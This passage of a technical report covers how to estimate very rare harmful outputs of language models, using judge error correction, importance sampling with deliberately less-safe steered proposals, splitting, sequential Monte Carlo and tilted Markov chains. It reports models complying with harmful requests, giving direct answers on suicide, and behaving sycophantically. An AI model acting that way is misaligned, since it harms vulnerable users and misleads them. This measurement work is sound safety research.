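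With 10,000 answers per request, far smaller error rates matter. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 7,400 would mark 74% of requests as harmful, enough to account for the entire figure for Llama-3.1-8B. The results for Olmo-3-7B suggest that the judge is more accurate than that. About 82% of Olmo's requests had no flagged answer among 10,000, so if false alarms fall evenly across requests, the judge can't have wrongly flagged more than about one in 50,000 of its answers. At that rate, false alarms would mark only about 18% of Llama's requests as harmful. But Llama's answers may be harder to judge, particularly those that begin with a warning and then discuss the topic in general terms. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges are a potential source of error.

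Other studies have found error rates well above one in 50,000. In Larsen's tests at temperature 0, Qwen2.5-7B's answers received inconsistent labels on 81 prompts. The judge alone caused the inconsistency on at least nine of these prompts, about 1% of all prompts tested.

#### A worked example

Suppose the true risk is one in 100,000, and the judge catches 90% of harmful answers but wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. A million completions would give roughly these results:

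| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 1,000 | 998,990 | 999,990 |
| Total | 1,009 | 998,991 | 1,000,000 |

The measured risk of a harmful completion is about one in 1,000, a hundred times the true value, and more than 99% of the flagged completions are harmless. A second model that produced no harmful completions would get almost the same score. Drawing more completions makes the estimate more precise but does not correct the overestimate.

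#### Correcting the rate

Anyone who knows the judge's error rates can remove them from the result by solving the earlier formula for the true risk. If $m$ is the measured rate, $s$ the share of harmful answers caught and $f$ the share of harmless ones wrongly flagged, the corrected risk is

$$\hat r = \frac{m - f}{s - f}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They estimate $s$ and $f$ from answers that humans have also labelled and give a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in both.

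The correction works well for common outcomes. In one of their examples, about 200 human-labelled answers are enough for an interval narrower than 10 percentage points, provided that the judge has labelled a very large test set. For rare harm, the correction needs too many human labels to be practical. In the worked example, subtracting exactly 0.001 from the measured rate recovers the true risk. But if $f$ is estimated from 100,000 harmless answers labelled by humans, its standard error is about 0.0001, ten times the true risk. An estimate of 0.0009 for $f$ would make the corrected risk 12 times too high, while an estimate of 0.0011 would make it negative. Reducing the standard error to the size of the true risk would take about ten million human labels.

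A million completions would be too few even if $f$ were known exactly, because the number of false alarms would vary by about 32 from one set of a million to another, more than three times the nine genuine hits.

Comparing two models is also difficult because the judge may make more mistakes on one model's style of answer. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using one set of error rates for both models can then bias the comparison. If $f$ were 0.0010 for one model and 0.0012 for the other, applying the first value to both would create a false difference of about two in 10,000, which is more than 20 times the true risk in the worked example. This could easily happen when comparing SFT and DPO, since the two methods can produce refusals with different wording.

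#### Reading the flagged answers

When harm is rare, reading the flagged answers can give a better estimate than correcting the total. In the worked example, people would read 1,009 answers instead of a million and find the nine harmful ones. The estimate would be nine in a million, with an interval of roughly 4 to 17 in a million from the small count alone. Reading only a sample would help little, because 100 flagged answers would contain about one harmful one.

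Manual review of flagged answers cannot recover harmful ones that the judge missed, and checking random unflagged answers helps very little at these rates. If reviewers read 3,000 of them and found no harm, up to 0.1% of the unflagged answers could still be harmful, which is 100 times the total risk. It is better to estimate $s$ by running the judge on a few hundred answers already known to be harmful, then divide the confirmed rate by $s$. Those answers should resemble the ones the model would produce, or the estimate could be wrong.

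Counting the requests with at least one harmful answer takes even less work, because reviewers can stop at the first confirmed case for each request. They do need a written standard for what counts as harmful. Larsen's two judges had the same instructions, but the share of prompts with inconsistent labels for Llama 3.1 8B was 32% under one judge and 27.3% under the other.

### Larger and newer models

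The models in these experiments are small, and all but Olmo 3 date from 2024 or earlier. Larsen's tests, with 20 answers to each prompt, also covered two somewhat newer models, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Qwen3 refused most often, in 92.5% of its answers compared with 78.5% for Gemma, but the label changed at least once between its answers to the same prompt on 27.7% of prompts, compared with 18.4% for Gemma. A high average refusal rate therefore doesn't mean that a model refuses consistently. Many of the changes were between refusal and partial help, so these figures aren't rates of serious harm.

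*Beyond Simulations* (2026) repeatedly sampled much larger models' answers to 30 questions related to suicide. For the six questions that clinicians rated most dangerous, GPT-5 gave no direct answers, GPT-5.1 gave them 13.67% of the time and GPT-5.2 0.17% of the time. These percentages are consistent with 100 answers per question, which would make 0.17% one answer in 600. A test with one answer per question would probably have missed it. Over all 30 questions, DeepSeek V3 gave direct answers 19.1% of the time on average, all from ten of the questions. A direct answer isn't always harmful, especially when the question is less dangerous.

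*CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, ran each prompt three times on seven frontier models. The share of unacceptable responses ranged from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58.0% for GPT-5.4. When failures are this common, three runs are enough to compare averages over many prompts, but too few to estimate the risk of any one prompt well. Even a prompt with a 63% risk of failure on each run has a 5% chance of passing all three.

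Developers' own reports also focus on averages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, gives results for harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), 5.33% of responses facilitated the requested harm. With the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer site, the figure for the same weights was 0.47%. Both tests left out the separate safeguards that Anthropic adds in production.

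Anthropic says the model scored worse than its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, mostly because of questions about illegal drugs. The model often declined the explicit request but then added practical detail meant to reduce harm, and the deliberately conservative grading counted many of these answers as failures. A narrower definition of harm would therefore give a lower failure rate.

Three of Anthropic's other recent models produced no harmful responses to single child-safety requests in the same configuration without a system prompt. The earlier bound still applies, so if a model gave no harmful responses in 1,000 independent answers, its average risk could be as high as 0.3%.

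OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports error rates on conversations chosen because earlier models handled them badly. OpenAI warns that these rates don't represent ordinary traffic, so multiplying them by the number of daily users would greatly overstate the harm. In another of the card's tests, automated attackers get several attempts, and the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all of them. This measures persistence more directly than an average does, but the attackers change their approach after each reply, so the result can't be converted into the risk of a single fixed prompt.

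## How does importance sampling measure harm too rare to count?

Importance sampling draws completions from a second model, the proposal, which produces harm often, and then corrects for the difference between the two models. On requests where naive sampling can check the result, this has reduced the number of draws needed by a factor of 10 to 20. But if the proposal almost never produces one kind of harm, the estimate usually leaves that kind out, and its error bars still look normal.

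### Reweighting draws from another model

Call the model under test the target. As before, $p(x)$ is its probability for completion $x$ and $h(x)$ is the harm judge's verdict. If $q(x)$ is the proposal's probability for the same text, multiplying and dividing by it turns the query risk into an average over the proposal's completions:

$$Q = \sum_x p(x)\,h(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x)$$

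To estimate it, the tester draws $n$ completions from the proposal and averages the verdicts, each multiplied by the weight $p/q$:

$$\hat Q = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

A harmful completion that the proposal produces 1,000 times as often as the target does therefore counts as a thousandth of a hit. By the first equation, every term has expected value $Q$, so the estimator is unbiased, which means its average over many repetitions of the experiment approaches the true risk. This requires only that the proposal give some probability to every harmful completion the target can produce.

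Suppose the target answers harmfully once in a million draws and the proposal half the time, and both produce the same harmful texts in the same proportions. Each harmful draw from the proposal then has a weight of 0.000002. A thousand draws from the proposal contain about 500 harmful ones, which gives an estimate of one in a million with a relative error of about 3%. Naive sampling would need a billion draws to be as accurate.

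### What decides the accuracy

Real proposals don't match the target's harmful texts so neatly. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, give the variance of the estimate relative to the true risk as

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat Q)}{Q^2} = \frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{1 + \chi^2(p_H \,\|\, q_H)}{q(H)} - 1\right]$$

Here $q(H)$ is the hit rate, the share of the proposal's completions that are harmful. The distributions $p_H$ and $q_H$ cover only the harmful completions, under the target and the proposal respectively. The term $1 + \chi^2$ is the average of $p_H/q_H$ over the target's harmful completions, and it equals 1 when the two distributions match. If the proposal is the target itself, the formula reduces to the error of naive sampling.

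The ideal proposal is $p_H$. Its hit rate is 1 and its mismatch is zero, so the variance is also zero. Every draw has a weight of exactly $Q$, so a single draw would be enough to determine the risk. But computing $p_H(x) = p(x)h(x)/Q$ requires already knowing $Q$, and sampling from $p_H$ by discarding harmless completions takes as much computation as naive sampling.

A few completions with huge weights can dominate the variance, which then overstates the number of draws that a good estimate needs. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that the KL divergence is a better guide. If the logarithms of the weights don't vary too much, the required number of draws is roughly

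$$n \approx e^{\mathrm{KL}(p_H \| q)} = \frac{e^{\mathrm{KL}(p_H \| q_H)}}{q(H)}$$

At a hit rate of 10%, importance sampling needs about 1,500 draws if the two distributions of harmful completions diverge by 5 nats, 220,000 if they diverge by 10 nats, and almost five billion if they diverge by 20. With far fewer draws, the estimate will probably be too low.

In *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) found an exact condition for reliability that holds however much the weights vary. The estimate becomes reliable only when $n$ is far larger than the completion's weight divided by the true risk $Q$, for nearly all harmful completions drawn at random from the target. In naive sampling every weight is 1, so $n$ must be far larger than $1/Q$.

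### A less safe version of the same model

Angell and colleagues make the proposal from the target by shifting the model's internal activations by an adjustable amount so that it refuses less often. A stronger shift produces more harmful answers, but they resemble the target's own harmful answers less closely.

Mixing the target back into the altered model brings the proposal closer to the target. At each step, the proposal's next-token probabilities are a weighted average of the two models' probabilities, with weight $\alpha$ on the target and $1-\alpha$ on the altered model. Each token's probability is therefore at least $\alpha$ times its probability under the target.

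The proposal can also switch to the unaltered target model after a set number of tokens. Each later token then has the same probability under both models, so only the opening affects the weight. This works well when the opening largely determines whether the answer is harmful. In the earlier "Sure" example, the proposal would only need to produce that word more often. Switching helps less when an answer begins as a refusal and turns harmful later.

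That leaves three settings to choose: the strength of the shift, the share $\alpha$ and the handover point. Angell and colleagues look for the combination with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(p_H \| q)$, which is the one that gives the target's harmful completions the highest average log-probability. They can't sample those completions cheaply, so they use importance sampling here as well. They draw $k$ completions under randomly chosen settings, weight them by $w$, the target's probability divided by that of the random mixture, and pick the settings $\phi$ that minimise

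$$-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} w(x_i)\, h(x_i)\, \log q_\phi(x_i)$$

This is the cross-entropy method. The same sampled completions can be used to compare all the settings, because scoring an existing completion under new settings takes a single pass through the model. Angell and colleagues chose the settings using 10% of their requests and kept them for the rest.

In support of the criterion, Beh and colleagues proved that a proposal closer to $p_H$ than the target is, as measured by this divergence, must produce harm at least as often as the target does. In practice, though, the search uses only the harmful completions drawn under some candidate setting, so it cannot favor a setting for covering a kind of harm that none of the draws contained.

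### How well the estimates agree with counting

The test used the 313 StrongREJECT requests and five models from the 10,000-draw counts. Estimates from 1,000 proposal draws per request agreed with the counts for most requests. Angell and colleagues put the overall saving at 10 to 20 times and report that 500 draws are enough for risks of around one in 10,000. For all five models, the chosen settings gave a smaller error than the other strengths they tried. The saving applies only to the final draws and excludes the extra work of building the altered model and choosing its settings, which is shared across all the requests.

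The comparison left out requests for which the count was zero, so it tests the method only down to risks of roughly one in 10,000. Some published estimates are far lower. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate was $5 \times 10^{-12}$ for Phi-4 and exactly zero for Qwen2.5-7B. The zero means only that the proposal produced no harmful answer. The Phi-4 figure could be right, but a proposal that misses most of the target's harmful answers would also give a very low number.

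The method also works for faults other than compliance with harmful requests. Angell and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts), using 20 harmless but leading questions per fault. One question asked the model to agree that nine-to-five work schedules are outdated, and another asked about the mating habits of the nonexistent "Pacific Tree Octopus". A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the fault and for coherence, and an answer counted as faulty only if both scores were at least 50. The coherence threshold was needed because a heavily altered model can produce nonsense.

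Importance sampling was at least as accurate as naive sampling at every sample size. The advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was the rarer fault in both models. Angell and colleagues chose leading questions because ordinary questions would produce these faults too rarely to check the estimates by counting.

An outside test gave worse results. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) used the estimator as a baseline for their own method on Llama-3.1-8B, averaging five runs of 1,024 draws each.

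| Type of request | Risk from 10,000 naive draws | Importance-sampling estimate | Harmful share of the proposal's draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 2.34% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 1.88% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 0.39% |

In the first two rows, the proposal produced harm less often than the target did, so it gave no advantage. 1,024 naive draws would have found about 27 harmful answers in the first row and 39 in the second. Better settings might have fixed the proposal, so the test mainly shows how a poor one performs. The risks in the test are also common enough to count.

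The average estimate was closer for a rarer event, a small story-writing model producing toxic text about once in 80,000 draws. It was $1.67 \times 10^{-5}$, compared with $1.24 \times 10^{-5}$ from counting. But the estimates from 40 runs had a standard deviation of $3.7 \times 10^{-5}$, higher than the roughly $2.9 \times 10^{-5}$ that naive sampling would have had with the same 14,336 draws, although most naive runs would have found no toxic text. Owen (2018) warns in *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance.

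### Harm that the proposal misses

Suppose the target can produce two kinds of harm on the same prompt. The proposal produces harm A half the time, as in the first example, but almost never produces harm B.

| | Probability under the target | Probability under the proposal | Weight of each hit | Expected hits in 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm A | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 2 | 0.000002 | 500 |
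| Harm B | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 100 | 0.0001 |

The true risk is 11 in a million. A thousand draws will almost certainly contain only A, so the estimate will be about one in a million, roughly an eleventh of the true risk. The standard error calculated from those draws is about 3% of the estimate, which makes the result look precise.

The estimator is still unbiased. In one run out of 10,000, a single B appears with its weight of 100 and raises the estimate to about 10%, some 9,000 times too high. Averaged over all runs, these rare overestimates exactly balance the common underestimates, but any single run is likely to give an underestimate.

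This proposal is also worse than naive sampling. The weight of B divided by the true risk is about nine million, so by Beh and colleagues' condition the tester needs far more than nine million draws. The corresponding number for naive sampling is 91,000.

Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that the variance estimated from the draws is a flawed check in general. For any tolerance, the estimate will probably fall below it within a fixed number of draws, however badly the two distributions match. Their bound on that number is astronomically large, so the theorem matters mainly in principle, but they also give a practical example with coin flips in which the estimated error stayed small while the real error did not.

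Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest instead accepting the result if the largest weight is a small share of the total, for example below 1%. In the example with A and B, the share would be about 0.2%, so the faulty estimate would pass. They acknowledge this weakness and give a similar counterexample, in which half of the target's probability lies on one outcome that the proposal hardly ever produces.

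A partial defence is to sample some of the completions from the target. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, showed that including the target in the mixture limits the weights. If half of the completions are sampled entirely from the target, no weight can exceed 2, which removes the large overestimates. But B would still appear only about once in 200,000 draws, and a run of 1,000 would miss it 99.5% of the time. With this mixture, the tester needs at most about twice as many draws as with naive sampling.

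Angell and colleagues mix token by token, which gives weaker protection. With $\alpha = 0.5$, each token's ratio can reach 2, so the weight over 20 tokens could in principle be as high as about a million, though an early handover lowers that limit.

#### When the definition of harm changes

Liu and colleagues measured how much an estimate can miss. They designed the proposal distribution for story continuations that scored at least 5 on a toxicity scale, then reused the same samples with a lower threshold.

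| Lowest score that counts as toxic | Probability by naive sampling | Importance-sampling estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0044% | 0.0045% | +3% |
| 4.5 | 0.0066% | 0.0053% | −20% |
| 4 | 0.0122% | 0.0078% | −36% |
| 3 | 0.0289% | 0.0121% | −58% |

The proposal distribution had concentrated on the most toxic stories, so it seldom produced the milder ones that the wider definitions added. A safety team that broadens its policy on harmful content would face the same problem with its stored samples and would have to choose new settings and sample again.

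### PosteriorBench

Checking whether a proposal misses some kinds of harm requires a large collection of the target's own rare outputs. Xun and colleagues built one in November 2026 by drawing one billion answers, 50 million for each of 20 real user prompts. To limit the compute needed, they used a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and stopped each answer at 50 tokens.

They labelled the answers for seven behaviours that a simple text search can detect, such as profanity, a Chinese character in an English answer or a mention of goblins. These behaviours stand in for more serious faults, and detecting them by text search rules out judge error. They selected 21 combinations of prompt and behaviour as tasks, with the probability of the behaviour ranging from about 0.00001 to 0.1.

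For each task, a method builds a proposal that must show the behaviour in at least 10% of its answers. The benchmark then compares those answers with real ones from the target using two KL divergences:

- The forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p_H \| q_H)$, averages over the target's real hits. It is large when the proposal misses answers that the target does give.
- The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q_H \| p_H)$, averages over the proposal's hits. It is large when the proposal gives answers that the target would hardly ever give.

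In the example with harms A and B, the forward divergence is 13.7 nats because most real hits are B. The reverse divergence is only 2.4 nats because A is also a real kind of hit, though less common. Xun and colleagues show that an estimate can fall below the truth by at most a factor of $e$ raised to the reverse divergence measured on the estimate's own draws. In the example, that factor is $e^{2.4}$, or 11, which equals the actual shortfall. Calculating the reverse divergence requires the true risk, so a tester who doesn't know that risk can't use the divergence as a warning.

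#### No method was both cheap and faithful

Low-compute methods, which add an instruction to the prompt or shift the activations, stopped improving after about 100,000 model runs and remained far from the real distribution. Supervised fine-tuning on real hits kept improving and caught up with them after about a million runs. None of the more elaborate training methods from earlier work clearly beat supervised fine-tuning.

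Fine-tuning had an advantage because it learned from exact samples of the distribution it was meant to copy, and maximising their likelihood directly reduces the forward divergence. The other training methods learn from hits they find during training. On the eight rarest tasks, the original model produced a hit less than once in 10,000 draws, so those methods often had almost nothing to learn from, and most of their failures were on such tasks.

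But fine-tuning gets its examples by naive sampling, which importance sampling is supposed to make unnecessary. At about a million runs, the median training set held 304 hits, enough to estimate the probability to within about 6% without the proposal. A proposal trained this way is more useful for producing further examples to study.

Xun and colleagues also used the proposals to estimate the probabilities, with 960 draws each. Fine-tuning at its largest budget was the most accurate, with an average error of about a factor of four, while the best prompt-based methods were wrong by a factor of about 20 to 90. Chatterjee and Diaconis's formula for the number of draws required predicted which estimates were reliable. The median estimate was about 7% too low when the formula required fewer than 960 draws. When it required more, most estimates were too low, and the shortfall grew with the number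 required.

#### Which proposals did better

Shifting the activations, as Angell and colleagues do, reached the 10% hit rate on 12 of the 21 tasks and failed every time on the other nine. Success depended more on the behaviour than on its rarity. In a wider set of 108 combinations, the method never failed on profanity or Chinese characters and always failed on mentions of ChatGPT or goblins. A proposal that reached the hit rate could still match the target distribution poorly. On one profanity task, the proposal's hits were near-gibberish containing swear words, and both divergences were close to 50 nats. The good agreement on harmful requests may therefore not hold for every kind of fault.

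Angell and colleagues' other idea, mixing the proposal with the target and switching to the target, worked better. It lowered both divergences for every method that Xun and colleagues combined it with.

Choosing the proposal with the highest hit rate worked badly. For a review of *The Old Man and the Sea* containing an em dash, the prompt with the highest hit rate was an instruction to mark section headings with em dashes. It produced a hit 99% of the time, but the text was unlike the target's own. An instruction to use em dashes within ordinary prose produced a hit only 17% of the time but had half the reverse divergence. Combining up to 16 prompts lowered the forward divergence further, since different prompts can cover different kinds of hit.

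The benchmark's 10% requirement favors proposals that raise the hit rate too far. When Xun and colleagues lowered it to 1%, at a budget of about 500,000 runs, the average forward divergence of fine-tuning fell from 10.0 to 4.6 nats and its median hit rate fell from 24% to 7.9%. With these values, the number of draws given by the formula falls from about 92,000 to 1,300. The averages hide large differences between tasks, but a proposal with a lower hit rate can clearly be better.

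#### Larger models and longer answers

Xun and colleagues repeated the tests of the cheap methods on Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, using two tasks per model, and the divergences were all still high. They did not train proposals at that size because of the cost.

They also tested two faults that a model had to judge, in answers of up to 2,048 tokens from the small model. On the chosen prompt, direct encouragement of suicide had a probability of 0.022%, and false claims to have a body had a probability of 0.086%. Every method did worse on these faults than on the main tasks. Explicitly instructing the model to encourage suicide never reached the required 10% hit rate. Fine-tuning reached it only after so many passes over the same examples that the model had largely memorised them. With the 1% requirement, fine-tuning could stop much earlier, and it had the lowest divergence in both directions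 on the false claims.

### Access, length and reasoning

Calculating the importance weights requires the probabilities that both models give to every token of a completion. Angell and colleagues also need the model's parameters to shift its activations, though they suggest that future proposals might need only the output probabilities and the ability to write the start of the model's answer. An outside tester who receives only text can't use the method. The probabilities must also reflect the sampling settings used in deployment. If a service uses top-p sampling, a completion that contains a discarded token has a target probability of zero and should contribute nothing to the estimate.

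The judge's false alarms are still a problem. A harmless refusal can have a weight near 1 or above, while a real hit in the first example has a weight of 0.000002. One wrongly flagged refusal could therefore outweigh every real hit in the sample.

Long answers make the weights less stable because the divergence adds up over tokens. Suppose the proposal differs from the target by an average of 0.05 nats per token on harmful answers. Over 50 tokens the total is 2.5 nats, which multiplies the required number of draws by 12. Over 200 tokens the total is 10 nats and the factor is 22,000, and over 2,000 tokens the total is 100 nats and the factor is about 2.7 × 10^43. Switching from the proposal to the target early in the answer stops this growth, but it helps only if the target then continues to a harmful answer often enough by itself.

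Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before the answer, are a hard case for the same reason. Angell and colleagues outline an extension in which the judge reads only the final answer $a$ but the weight covers the reasoning $r$ as well:

$$\frac{p(r, a)}{q(r, a)}\, h(a)$$

The weight then includes every token of the reasoning, even though many chains of reasoning could lead to the same answer. For conversations, their proposed formula multiplies the weights over all the model's turns and requires a simulated user to reply to the model. They tested neither extension, citing the compute required.

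## What other estimators reach very small probabilities?

Several estimators reach probabilities too small to measure by counting harmful samples. Some break one rare event into a series of more common ones, and others measure harm in an altered model and extrapolate. In tests on whole answers so far, they have been up to about 30 times more efficient than naive sampling, and sometimes no more efficient. The smallest probabilities in tests where the true value is known are around one in a billion, for the simpler problem of a single token.

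### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting needs a score $s$ that rises as a completion gets closer to the rare event. The tester sets rising thresholds $L_1 < \dots < L_K$, the last of which marks the event itself, and multiplies the chances of getting from each threshold to the next:

$$P(s \ge L_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1}), \qquad L_0 = -\infty$$

If one completion in ten passes each threshold, six thresholds reach a probability of one in a million. The tester draws 1,000 completions and keeps the 100 or so that pass the first threshold. The tester then copies these until there are 1,000 again, and varies the copies at random while keeping them above the threshold. The tester repeats these steps at each later threshold. In the adaptive version, the tester sets each threshold from the current scores, for example at the start of the top tenth.

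In the ideal case, the $N$ members of each population are independent. With $p_k$ as the chance of passing threshold $k$, the relative error is about

$$\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \frac{1-p_k}{N p_k}} = \sqrt{6 \times \frac{0.9}{1{,}000 \times 0.1}} \approx 0.23$$

This takes 6,000 samples, while naive sampling would need about 18.5 million for the same error. The spacing of the thresholds matters little as long as no single step is rare. With the same 6,000 samples, 20 thresholds that each pass about half the population give an error of 26%, but two thresholds that each pass one in 1,000 give an error of more than 80%.

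Real populations do worse than this because copies of one survivor resemble each other. If all 1,000 members descend from two or three early survivors, they contain far less information than 1,000 independent draws.

Splitting is useless with a yes-or-no judge. Every harmless completion scores 0, so there can be no intermediate thresholds, and the first step must already reach the one-in-a-million event. The judge that Angell and colleagues used has five possible scores, which allows thresholds at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. These help only if intermediate scores are fairly common. If nearly every answer is a refusal with a score of 0, the first threshold is almost as hard to reach as the last. A reward model, or a classifier's probability that an answer is harmful, provides finer steps.

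### Copying promising partial answers

A language model writes from left to right, so a tester can also copy an unfinished answer and let the model complete each copy differently. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) does this with many partial answers at once, repeatedly dropping the unpromising ones and duplicating the others.

Harm may not be visible until an answer is finished, so the method needs a forecast. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) uses a learned twist function $\psi_t$, which ideally gives each partial answer the probability that its finished version will be harmful. Earlier SMC work on language models had looked only at the current token or a few steps ahead. If the model itself writes each new token, a partial answer's weight at step $t$ and the final estimate from $N$ partial answers are

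$$w_t = \frac{\psi_t(x_1, \dots, x_t)}{\psi_{t-1}(x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})}, \qquad \hat Q = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_t^{(i)}$$

with $\psi_0 = 1$ and $\psi_T$ equal to the harm judge's verdict.

In the earlier example, 4.7% of answers open with "Sure" and 90% of those are harmful. Of 1,000 partial answers, about 47 would open that way. With a perfect twist and almost no harm after other openings, the first average would be $47 \times 0.9 / 1{,}000$, or about 4.2%, which is already the correct probability of harm. Resampling would then fill the population with "Sure" openings, and the later averages would stay close to 1. But if only one answer in a million opened with "Sure", none of the 1,000 would, so resampling would have no such openings to copy. The twist must then also raise the probability of that token, and importance weights must correct for the change.

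*Foresight* (2026), which develops the method for rare events in general, notes that the estimate is unbiased with any positive twist, even a bad one. As with importance sampling, an unbiased estimate can still be far too low in nearly every run. Using the twist's own forecast as the answer would be riskier, because a miscalibrated forecast is biased and has no error bar.

Learning a good twist is hard when the model almost never produces the behaviour. Xun and colleagues had the same difficulty training proposals for PosteriorBench. Rising thresholds can help, because a twist for a mild version of the behaviour can produce examples for learning a twist for a more severe one. Liu and colleagues combined twists with rising thresholds in *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models*, published in August 2026. Like all splitting, the multilevel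 part depends on a graded score. When Liu and colleagues compared estimators that October, they used the ordinary twisted version as the baseline, so the results below do not show how much the added levels help.

#### Splitting without a learned forecast

The October method, weighted ensemble, needs no training. The original model writes every token, and at regular checkpoints the method sorts the partial answers into bins and gives each bin the same number of copies. Suppose 1,000 partial answers each have a weight of 0.001, with 980 in an ordinary-looking bin and 20 in a suspicious one. Each bin then gets 500 copies. The ordinary copies share a weight of 0.98, or 0.00196 each, and the suspicious copies share 0.02, or 0.00004 each. The estimate is the total weight of the answers that turn out harmful.

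Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased for any choice of bins, but poor bins make it noisy. A toxicity score is not very informative for the first few words of a story, so their best versions group partial answers first by the model's internal activations and later by the score.

On the earlier toxic-story task, where the true probability is about one in 80,000, the best bins needed a little under half as many draws as naive sampling for the same precision. Bins based only on the toxicity score needed about 2.6 times as many draws as naive sampling, and random bins needed more than five times as many. Twisted SMC gave estimates that averaged close to the truth but varied so much between runs that it would have needed about twice as many draws as naive sampling. The twofold reduction came from the better settings among many combinations of layers and switching points, so a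 tester without a known answer to check against might not achieve it.

The table extends the earlier comparison on Llama-3.1-8B to these two methods, again with 1,024 draws per run.

| Type of request | 10,000 naive draws | Twisted SMC | Weighted ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.18% | 2.23% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 0.79% | 3.19% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0 | 0.31% |

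Twisted SMC's estimates were too low every time. Weighted ensemble's estimates were much closer, but naive sampling also works well at these probabilities. On disinformation, the weighted-ensemble estimates had a standard deviation of 0.52 percentage points, and an estimate from 1,024 naive draws would have a standard deviation of about 0.50.

Its clearer advantage is that the samples remain useful when the definition of harm changes. After Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold from 5 to 3, the versions that used activations produced estimates within about 2% of the true value from their stored samples. The twisted SMC estimate was 61% too low, about as inaccurate as the importance sampling estimate.

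### Rewriting one answer many times

A Markov chain method starts from one completion and keeps revising it. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, borrowed theirs from physics, where researchers use it to study rare changes in molecules. It samples from a tilted version of the model,

$$p_\lambda(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{-\lambda \phi(x)}$$

where $\phi$ is the property of interest and $\lambda$ sets the direction and strength of the tilt. RePULSe's target distribution has the same form.

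At each step, the method cuts the current completion at a random point and has the model write a new ending. For completions of fixed length, it accepts the new version with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; e^{-\lambda\,[\phi(x_{\text{new}}) - \phi(x_{\text{old}})]}\right)$$

and otherwise keeps the old one. With $\lambda = -2$, it always accepts a revision that raises $\phi$ by 1, and accepts one that lowers $\phi$ by 1 about 14% of the time. The model's own probabilities cancel out of this rule because the model wrote both endings. The tester therefore needs only text and a way to make the model continue a partial answer, which an outside tester can sometimes have.

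Dorman and colleagues recovered probabilities under the original model by running chains at several values of $\lambda$ and combining them with MBAR (multistate Bennett acceptance ratio), a method from computational chemistry. Chains with neighbouring tilts produce overlapping values of $\phi$. MBAR finds the scaling constants that make the chains consistent where they overlap, which links the far tail to ordinary completions step by step.

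They applied this to TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on simple children's stories, and measured readability and log-probability, not harm. The readability index rises with longer words and longer sentences:

$$\text{ARI} = 4.71\,\frac{\text{characters}}{\text{words}} + 0.5\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 21.43$$

Dorman and colleagues estimated how often a model meant for young children writes a hard-to-read story, which counts as a fault. They compared direct sampling with Markov chains, using about 400 million tokens for each method. Direct sampling produced 4.2 million completions, so it could detect almost nothing rarer than one in four million. The chains gave estimates orders of magnitude lower, and their confidence intervals in the tails were much narrower relative to the estimates.

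There is no independent check on the lowest values. When Dorman and colleagues compared the full chains with chains half as long, some tail estimates changed by almost their full value. They conclude that those estimates probably have the right order of magnitude. They also had to discard chains that had not settled, leaving about seven million of the eight million completions.

Many of the least readable rare stories repeated a syllable such as "ru" dozens of times, and the model assigned some of them a surprisingly high probability. Such examples could be as useful to a safety team as the estimate.

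Using the method on harm would require a suitable $\phi$. Readability can guide the chain because it changes a little with almost every revision, but a judge's verdict stays at zero until an answer becomes harmful. Dorman and colleagues say that properties like this need a smoothly varying substitute that correlates well with the property itself. A chain could also settle on one kind of harmful answer and seldom reach another, because it would have to pass through many harmless versions to get there.

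### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Logit path extrapolation, introduced in 2026, also uses a less safe version of the model but does not reweight its answers. It blends the two models' logits at every token:

$$z(\alpha) = \alpha\, z_{\text{original}} + (1-\alpha)\, z_{\text{less safe}}$$

The blend is the less safe model at $\alpha = 0$ and the original model at $\alpha = 1$. The tester measures how often the blend complies with a harmful request at values of $\alpha$ where compliance is common, then extends the trend to $\alpha = 1$.

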